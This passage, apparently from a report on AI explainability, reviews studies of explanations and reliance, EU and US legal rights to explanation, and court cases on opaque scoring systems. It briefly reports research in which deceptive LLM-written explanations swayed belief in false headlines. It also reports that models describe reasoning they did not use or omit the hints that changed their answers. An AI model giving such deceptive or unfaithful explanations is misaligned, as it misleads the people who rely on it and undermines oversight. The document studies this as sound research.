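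Fok and Weld (2023) make the related argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the user verify the answer. This accounts for much of the disappointing evidence. If a system marks a path through a maze, the user can follow it to confirm that the exit is the right one. But if a bank's model refuses a loan applicant because of her debts, even a perfectly faithful explanation does not prove that she would default. The loan officer learns the reason for the refusal but gains little help in deciding whether to agree with it.

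Changing how people use an AI's advice can help them more than explaining the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that force people to think, such as making them give their own answer before they see the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. This is another reason not to choose a design by asking users which they prefer.

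Some evidence suggests that explanations also have benefits that accuracy does not measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions and reports that explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer. Fairness is a narrower aim than appropriate reliance in general, and an explanation designed for it may be more likely to succeed than a general list of important features.

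### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, heat maps or numbers. Language models produce fluent arguments for their answers, which are more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answer when it came with supporting details, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

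Contradictions and sources both gave readers something to check. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, and they can use a source to check the explanation. But models that write better contradict themselves less often, so as models improve, readers may lose one of the few clues that an explanation is wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from information about the model's uncertainty, which DARPA would have classed under strengths and weaknesses rather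 than rationale.

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) compared explanations in different tones, such as formal and humorous, and found that tone can also influence people's decisions. The effect depended on whether the AI acted as an assistant, an expert or a source of second opinions, and in some of these roles it also depended on who the user was. Making an explanation's tone friendlier may therefore change what people decide.

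Explanations designed to mislead can do harm. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to judge news headlines. Some saw an AI label a true headline false or a false one true, and others saw the same wrong label with an explanation. The deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than the labels alone did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. People were less convinced when the argument was logically invalid. When the logic is valid but the facts are false, a reader can detect the deception only by knowing or checking the facts.

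### An unfavourable court decision

All these users could accept or reject what the AI said. The person on the receiving end of a decision, such as the loan applicant, can only live with it or challenge it. A 2026 press release, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment on people in this position by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the assistance of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. All the answers were on a seven-point scale:

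| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are substantial changes for a short text, but the headline claim that people "trust" such decisions is somewhat overstated. With an explanation, cognitive trust was just above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, affective trust was still below it, and people were still more inclined to appeal than not.

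An explanation of how the AI works in general lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of how the AI reached its recommendation. The general explanation contains nothing about a person's own case, so it cannot help them judge whether the court got their case right. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from receiving an explanation at all, rather than from learning the reasons for the decision.

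The researchers attribute this to respect. Marius Claudy, one of the team, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. In the statistical analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This percentage is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because the experimenters controlled who received an explanation but not who felt respected. Some people may say a court respects them because they already trust it.

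Research on real courts makes the respect interpretation more credible. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed defendants in Dutch criminal cases, where no AI was involved. Those who felt the court had treated them fairly trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived fairness was associated with 0.50 standard deviations more trust and 0.45 less intention to protest. These defendants had something at stake, but nobody had assigned them to fair or unfair treatment, and those pleased with the outcome may have remembered the hearing as fairer.

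On this reading, an explanation is valuable even if it changes no decision, because a court owes a losing party an account of what it did to her. On the other reading, an explanation that reduces appeals whether or not the decision was right leaves more mistakes in place, because appeals also exist to correct mistakes. The experiment cannot distinguish the two readings, because it varied only the explanation and gave participants no wrong decision to detect.

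Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and the court has decided 100 of these wrongly. Without explanations, half of each group appeals. A reassuring explanation might reduce this to 40% in both groups. An informative one might instead help people see whether they have a case, so that 35% of those with correct decisions appeal, and 80% of those with wrong ones:

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
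|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against correct decisions | 450 | 360 | 315 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| All appeals | 500 | 400 | 395 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody challenges | 50 | 60 | 20 |

Both explanations lead to almost the same number of appeals, but one leaves three times as many wrong decisions unchallenged as the other. A court that measured success by how much appeals fell could not tell which kind it was using, and the reassuring kind is easier to write.

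Some evidence suggests that explanations can reassure people even when they convey no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested such explanations in a program that recommended meals. People trusted the program about as much as they did with real explanations. The study had only 30 participants and only a meal was at stake, so it is a reason to run the same comparison for court decisions, but not evidence of how that would turn out.

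*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge's decisions were easier to interpret, and also when it gave the parties a hearing. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* found that people rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings than white and Hispanic participants did, which the study suggests may reflect a hope that AI would reduce bias. Averages across the public, including the Dublin experiment's, can hide differences like this.

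Participants in the Dublin experiment imagined losing a case and had only to tick a box about an appeal. A real appeal takes money and time, and the person deciding may be about to lose her home. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Someone with a real loss may be too angry for a paragraph about algorithms to make any difference, or too short of money to appeal at all.

The experiments on reliance have a similar limitation. Most participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a short time, and even the clinicians in the X-ray study diagnosed patients without seeing them in person. A loan officer who uses the same model every day for years might learn which of its explanations to distrust, or might stop reading them, and an hour-long experiment cannot show which is more likely.

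Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed research on AI in the UK's administrative, civil and family justice systems and mapped 45 tools in use or in development. She found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluations mostly asked operators whether the tools saved time. Sargeant considers experiments on attitudes a useful early indication of how people may respond, but no substitute for evidence of what happens to them. She also found no evaluation of whether human oversight of these tools works in practice, although official guidance treats it as the main safeguard.

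A court could begin to fill the gap by giving randomly chosen losing parties different explanations and recording how many appeal and how many succeed. In the example above, if higher courts always recognised a wrong decision, 10% of appeals would succeed with either no explanation or the reassuring one, and 20% with the informative one. Real appeal courts make mistakes, and Sargeant warns that legal data rarely show what the right answer was. Even so, if appeals fell but their success rate stayed the same, that would suggest that the explanations were discouraging people with good cases as much as people with bad ones.

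## Legal rights to an explanation and how they have been applied

Anyone who wants to appeal against a decision needs to know what to dispute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a way to find this out when a computer made the decision. It covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way, such as refusing someone a loan.

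Article 22 restricts these decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation may use them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them, or the person has given explicit consent. The person can generally also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide similar information without being asked.

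Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. None of these articles uses the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71. The recital is part of the preamble, so it can guide how courts read the articles but does not create rights of its own. On the narrow reading, a bank could tell every applicant that it considers income, debts and payment history, and would never have to say why it refused a particular applicant. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still described the right as contested, and described Articles 13 to 15 as granting mainly information about the process.

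The argument for the broader reading is that a person cannot challenge a decision without knowing how the organisation reached it, so information that does not tell her this is not meaningful. According to AlgoSoc (2024), Advocate General de la Tour took this view when he advised the EU's Court of Justice on the case that largely settled the matter. He added that the explanation should let the person verify that the method and criteria are consistent with the result and caused it.

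### SCHUFA and the gap between the bank and the scorer

An earlier case dealt with who has to answer a request for an explanation. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

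The Court rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The company that runs the model can therefore owe the applicant an explanation, even if another company sends the refusal. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

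### Dun & Bradstreet and the 10-euro phone contract

The next case, C-203/22, concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. Anyone who knew the score would therefore have expected her to get the contract and found the refusal harder to understand.

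An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic, or at least by not adequately explaining why it could not provide it. The customer then tried to enforce the ruling. The enforcement court did not know what to order the company to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice, which gave judgment on 27 February 2025.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was reached. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used and how.

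Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. Data Protection Hub adds that a full description of every step is not enough either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

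For the invented loan model from earlier, an explanation along these lines would be short. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%. It could write to the applicant: "We estimated your risk at 60%, based on your low income and a missed payment. Without the missed payment, it would have been 20%, and we would have approved the loan. With a higher income and the same missed payment, it would have been 30%, and we would still have refused." She can check whether the missed payment is on her record by mistake, and she knows that a pay rise alone would not have got her the loan.

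The judgment requires an explanation to be both faithful and easy to follow. Because it must describe what was "actually applied", a reason from a stock list is not enough, even if it convinces the customer. A printout of a large network's calculations is also unacceptable, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. Austrian law excluded the right of access, as a rule, where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company can still protect its model's formula, but it no longer decides alone what counts as a secret. The person may never see the material,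 and would then depend on the authority having the expertise to examine it.

### The Dutch guidance on opaque models

The court did not specify which explanation techniques would be good enough. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to do so in a 31-page draft in April 2026. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the draft in detail.

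The draft distinguishes a general explanation, which an organisation should offer before it makes any decision, from a personal one, which it gives on request. The personal explanation must cover the data used as factors, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how these led to the outcome. The organisation normally has one month to reply, and can take two more if the case is complex.

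The AP sorts models by how hard they are to explain. Its example of an easy one estimates the price of a house in Groningen as

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × (floor area in square metres)

so every extra square metre adds €5,000. The AP attributes the clarity of such models to three properties: equal changes in the input have equal effects, the effects always go in the same direction, and few factors interact. Not all of these are needed. In the invented loan model, removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 40 points for someone with a low income and by 20 for someone without, so the effects are unequal. The model is still easy to explain, because a table with four entries describes it completely.

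For harder models, the draft discusses feature attributions such as SHAP and LIME, and counterfactual explanations. It illustrates counterfactual explanations with the case of a Finnish man whose loan application a lender had automatically refused. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not use this to improve his next application, but it exposed possible discrimination, which the lender would not have revealed if it had limited its counterfactuals to things applicants can change.

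The AP doubts that either technique is enough by itself. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so an organisation may have to add information. For fully opaque models, the AP says in the draft that no sufficient technique seems to exist yet. It also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. A model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, has justified the answer without describing how it produced it.

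If the AP is right, an organisation that lets an opaque language model make such decisions may be unable to comply with the GDPR. In the draft, the AP does not ban these models but tells organisations to find out before deploying one whether they will be able to explain its decisions.

The AP's example about square roots is consistent with the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. The AP's broader claim that language models cannot explain themselves rests on a 2024 paper and is stronger than current evidence supports, because models often do mention the hint that changed their answer. The AP's practical conclusion still holds, because models omit the hint too often for an applicant to rely on their explanations.

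The draft's advice on wording is harder to reconcile with the evidence. It recommends telling a refused applicant plainly that the amount she asked for had the most significant impact, but explanation methods can disagree about which factor that is, and a plain statement hides the disagreement. The AP also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. This makes sense if the organisation knows what happened and is being evasive. When it relies on an approximation like LIME, removing "may" makes the letter clearer but less accurate. The organisation could instead say exactly what it tested, for example that it reran the application with a smaller loan and the model approved it.

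The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The AP would publish the final guidance later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop on the draft.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were suspended, and if their ratings stayed low, the software closed their accounts permanently. The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on automated decisions because no person was involved, and that it had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

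The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French authority through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority (AP) took it over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, and the AP says Uber has since stopped the practice.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count excludes suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one year. Uber's claim about permanent deactivations matters more, because if a person really did review each one, that part of the AP's case fails.

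The fine may well change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

Even if the fine stands, it does little to clarify how good an explanation has to be, because the AP's main objection was that no human looked at the decisions. The drivers' earlier cases are more relevant to that question. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes three rulings from April 2023 in which the Amsterdam appeal court largely granted drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms of Uber and Ola, another ride company, worked.

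A company can also respond to the fine by adding a human reviewer. The decision is then no longer automated, so Article 22 stops applying, and the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) may stop applying too. The AP has said that a reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and must use it when necessary. But the experiments in the previous section found that people often accept a system's wrong advice, and even sincere reviewers with full authority may do so. A driver's case could then be reviewed by someone who almost always agrees with the software, while she has a weaker claim to know why the software flagged her.

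### What reaches the people concerned

These rights have an effect only if organisations observe them and people use them. The AP looked at 29 Dutch debt collection agencies, which use algorithms to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and social media for information about debtors. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* says the AP sees a real chance that agencies make prohibited automated decisions without realising it. Metronieuws' *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) goes further, saying that some decisions turned out to be fully automated. The AP found that agencies do not always know the rules, and wants them to explain their algorithms clearly to debtors. The trade association told a newspaper that it could not yet judge whether the sample was typical of its members.

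PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention. The survey did not measure how many knew that they could ask for an explanation, but that right only helps people who request one.

The AP also expects good explanations to help organisations, because people who understand which factors count can judge whether an objection or application is worth making. This reasoning applies to informative explanations, but the Dublin experiment suggests that uninformative ones may reduce objections almost as much.

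PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores. The same month, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, even where a human could have made them. Experts told the Dutch parliament that the procedure being used is meant for technical corrections and that this change goes beyond them, according to a report by the Staten-Generaal (2026).

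### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation that covers some decisions involving a human reviewer. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system from a list that includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right would still apply if a loan officer read the model's score and then made the final decision.

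Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is less than the Court required of Dun & Bradstreet. A bank might satisfy Article 86 by writing that the model's score was the main ground for refusal, that the officer also considered the applicant's short employment, and that no other factor played a part. The applicant would learn how the bank used the score but not how the model calculated it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it supplements the GDPR.

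It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU has postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems, and *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) gives December 2027 as the date from which certain organisations must carry out an assessment before using one. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the Act originally set August 2026 as its starting date. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so in practice people may have difficulty using it before December 2027.

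### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered.

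Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Too many recent credit enquiries" is enough, even if she doesn't know how many would have been acceptable. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

When a lender uses a points system, the commentary allows more than one way to pick the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 65 points:

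| | Payment history | Income |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 35 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on payment history and 15 on income, so payment history ranks first. Compared with those who just passed, she is 10 short on payment history and 20 on income, so income ranks first. With only two factors, the letter would probably mention both. When a scorecard has thirty factors and the letter has room for four, the choice of comparison can determine which ones she learns about. Regulators accepted this effect in readable scorecards decades before the same problem arose with the choice of baseline in SHAP.

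The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said in 2022 guidance on complex algorithms that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand. A new administration can change such guidance, but the duty comes from the act and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for opaque models.

### New rules in California and Colorado

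The federal duty covers credit, and some states are extending similar duties to other decisions. From 1 January 2027, California's rules apply to businesses that use automated technology, without human involvement, to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or health care. A person will be able to ask for the purpose of the technology, information about its logic and the outcome in her case. The loan applicant might gain little, because much of the data that banks hold is already regulated by federal law and therefore falls outside the state's privacy law.

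Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to say how much the AI system contributed to it. The state delayed the law's effective date, and legislators took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189.

### How the duties match DARPA's requirements

All these duties concern the rationale. They differ in whether they also help someone predict the system:

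| Duty | Rationale | Strengths and weaknesses | Future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information given in advance | In general terms only | No | Partly: which factors count |
| GDPR, explanation on request | Yes | No | Partly, if it says what would change the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, but mainly the system's role | No | No |
| US credit notice | Yes, the principal reasons | No | No |
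| California's rules | Yes, the logic and the outcome | No | Partly, depending on how much of the logic a business gives |

None of them entitles the applicant to know how often the model is wrong about people like her, although this might be her best argument for a human review. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy and known limits, but that information goes to the organisation using the system, in this case the bank, and she would have to rely on the bank to read it.

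### Whether an opaque model could comply today

Suppose the bank replaces its simple model with a large neural network that uses 200 facts about each applicant, and a woman it refuses asks for an explanation. The bank can rerun her application, changing one fact at a time. It finds that the network would have approved her without the missed payment, or with £5,000 less debt, but not with a slightly higher income or a different postcode. Each of these statements is faithful to the network because the bank has observed the output.

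This is probably enough for the American notice, because the missed payment and the debt are specific, the network used them, and the bank does not have to explain how it used them. The bank should also be able to comply with Article 86 without much difficulty, since it knows what role the network's output played.

The GDPR is harder to satisfy. The statements fit the Court's suggestion about varying the data, but the Court did not say that they would always be enough, and they describe the procedure only where the bank has tested it. Changing one fact at a time takes 200 runs and misses facts that matter only in combination. Testing combinations would mean 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. The bank could run all of these for one applicant, but the results would not fit into a concise letter, so the applicant would have to trust the bank's choice of which to include.

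Whether such a letter complies depends on how complete an explanation the law requires. A few tested statements may be enough if she only has to be able to challenge the decision. But if she has to be able to check all of it, as the study cited by the AP assumes, probably no explanation of the network would qualify. In the cases described here, no court has yet had to choose between these standards for a large neural network.

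Explaining a decision is harder still when a language model reads the applicant's letters and bank statements, because the bank has no fixed list of facts to vary and the model's answers can differ from one run to the next. If the bank deleted a sentence about a gap in her employment and refusals fell from 90 runs in 100 to 30, that would be good evidence that the sentence mattered, but thousands of other words might have mattered too. Methods for examining the inside of the network are still too incomplete to show which ones did. The AP's doubts about opaque language models therefore seem justified for now.

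The bank could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to read the documents and fill in a form with, say, the applicant's income, debts and months in employment. A short list of rules would then make the decision from the form, and the bank could explain exactly how those rules led to the refusal. It still could not explain why the model entered "4 months" for employment, but the applicant knows how long she has been employed and can have the figure corrected if it is wrong.

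## Court cases on unexplained systems: public decisions, evidence and fault

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined when American law requires decision-makers to explain themselves. It generally does so when a decision has affected someone else, there is some reason to suspect a mistake, and finding an error would change something, for instance by entitling the person to compensation. In their view, an explanation should identify the main factors in the decision and show whether changing one of them would have changed the result. It need not follow every step of the computation, just as a witness need not describe the activity of her neurons.

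Reasons allow the person affected to dispute a decision and a judge to review it. Judges who hear a challenge to a government agency usually check whether the agency applied the law and considered the right facts, rather than making the decision again. This is hard if the agency cannot say what it considered. Reasons also help a court to assign fault, because negligence and fraud depend on what people knew, intended or relied on. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks (2019) expects judges to work out case by case what explanations to require, and thinks this suits the problem because different disputes need different explanations.

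A court may be unable to learn why a system produced a result because its owner knows how it works but won't say. A judge can fix that by ordering disclosure. If the system is an opaque model, however, disclosure yields millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. People call both kinds of system a "black box", so it is worth checking which kind each case involved.

### A secret risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

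Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool whose accuracy Rudin's three rules matched. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him on the two charges to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

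Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the state's supreme court rejected this argument for two main reasons and upheld the sentence. First, Loomis had seen everything the judge had seen, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could have corrected any wrong answers. Second, the score had not decided the matter, because other factors supported the same conclusion.

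The first reason addresses only errors in the inputs. Loomis could check what went into the calculation but not how much each answer counted. The loan applicant would be in the same position if the bank let her confirm the missed payment but didn't tell her whether that was why it refused the loan.

The court did limit the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must also warn the judge of four things:

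- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its owners must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

These four warnings give a judge reason to be cautious but no way to act on it, because a judge who reads them with a score of 8 out of 10 learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

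Much of the court's opinion concerns whether COMPAS had been validated. A New York study had found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department could not recommend it, but a 2010 study for the same department concluded that it was reliable. In the 2010 study, the scale for general reoffending scored 0.70, which met the conventional standard, but the scale for violence scored below it. The 0.70 is probably an AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The court declined to endorse any of these studies.

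The obstacle in *Loomis* was secrecy. Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it, in which case a disclosure order could have given Loomis what he asked for. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, one of the judges, Abrahamson, agreed with the result but added that a court using such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The human judge's reasons would then substitute for those missing from the score. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court whether the secrecy had violated his right to due process, one of the questions listed in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. In June 2017, the court declined to hear the case.

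### The Houston teachers

A month earlier, a federal court in Texas had taken a harder line on a secret score. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software called EVAAS. It divided each teacher's raw score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

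teacher's index = raw score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged its head teachers partly by whether it met that goal.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers and their union sued the district over scores calculated by SAS's software. Teachers facing dismissal have a right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found ample support for the claim that the district had denied them this. SAS kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district never checked the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had far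 more access to the code than a teacher would get, could not reproduce them. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the others'.

The district replied that the constitution does not entitle anyone to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. The court pointed out that an error of a hundredth of a point could move a teacher from one category to another (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). The court did not order SAS to publish its software. It said that if a public body bases such serious decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

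The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but did not finally decide the case. The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017), and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they had no way to verify.

The Texas court knew of *Loomis* and described the score in that case as a factor that had not determined the outcome. The Houston district, however, had told some teachers in writing that it was ending their employment because of their value-added scores, so the court had no separate human judgement to rely on. Secrecy was again the main obstacle, although the expert's failure suggests that partial disclosure would not have been enough.

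The court also separated two meanings of accuracy: whether the company had calculated the score correctly by its own method, and whether that method measures good teaching. The teachers won on the first. They lost on the second because the Constitution requires only that a policy have some rational connection to its aim, and a crude measure can meet that standard.

A large neural network might do well under this ruling. Anyone with its weights and the same input can rerun it and confirm the output exactly, so a teacher could verify that the calculation was correct, but she still would not know why the network had rated her as ineffective. The Houston case did not settle whether a court would accept such a rerun as enough detail to show an error, because SAS's secrecy prevented anyone there from verifying the scores.

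### Care budgets in Idaho and fraud flags in the Netherlands

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows that disclosure can expose a system's faults when its method is readable. Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and cut some of their budgets without explaining why. The state at first said that the formula was a trade secret. After the lawsuit led to its disclosure, the plaintiffs' experts found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or unreliable and built the formula on the small sample that was left. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was arbitrary and that the notices sent to people did not let them challenge their budgets properly.

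In this case, secrecy had hidden a bad formula. Someone trained in statistics could understand how it worked and explain what was wrong with it, which is harder with a network that has learned its own features. But the faults in the data would have been discovered with either kind of system, provided the state had to produce its records. For an opaque model, records of how it was built may be the most useful evidence a court can order its developers to hand over.

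SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people to investigate for fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not notify the people it flagged. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

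The claimants suspected that SyRI used self-learning methods. The state denied this but had not given the court the information it needed to check, so the court could not tell whether the system relied on an opaque model. The court counted the missing explanation against the state, because a state has to justify intruding on private life. Loomis, by contrast, had to prove that his sentencing judge had made an error.

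### What the reliability test requires

Courts also meet AI when one side offers its output as evidence. The judge then has to decide whether the jury should hear it at all. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert witnesses. The party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
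- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the expert has applied them reliably to the case

Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges have asked whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and what standards govern its use. An expert could meet all of these criteria with a method whose workings are only partly understood.

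An error rate is useful only if it fits how someone used the method. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches two people once in 100,000 comparisons. If police compare a picture of a robber with a suspect they already have, a false match is very unlikely. If they search a database of 2 million photographs, they should expect about 20 false matches. A jury that heard only "one in 100,000" would badly overestimate the strength of the evidence from the search. Explaining which facial features the network uses would not correct this mistake, because it lies in how people used the result.

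In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court considered whether a defendant may look behind the validation studies. Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program for analysing samples that contain DNA from several people. Such programs calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person did instead)

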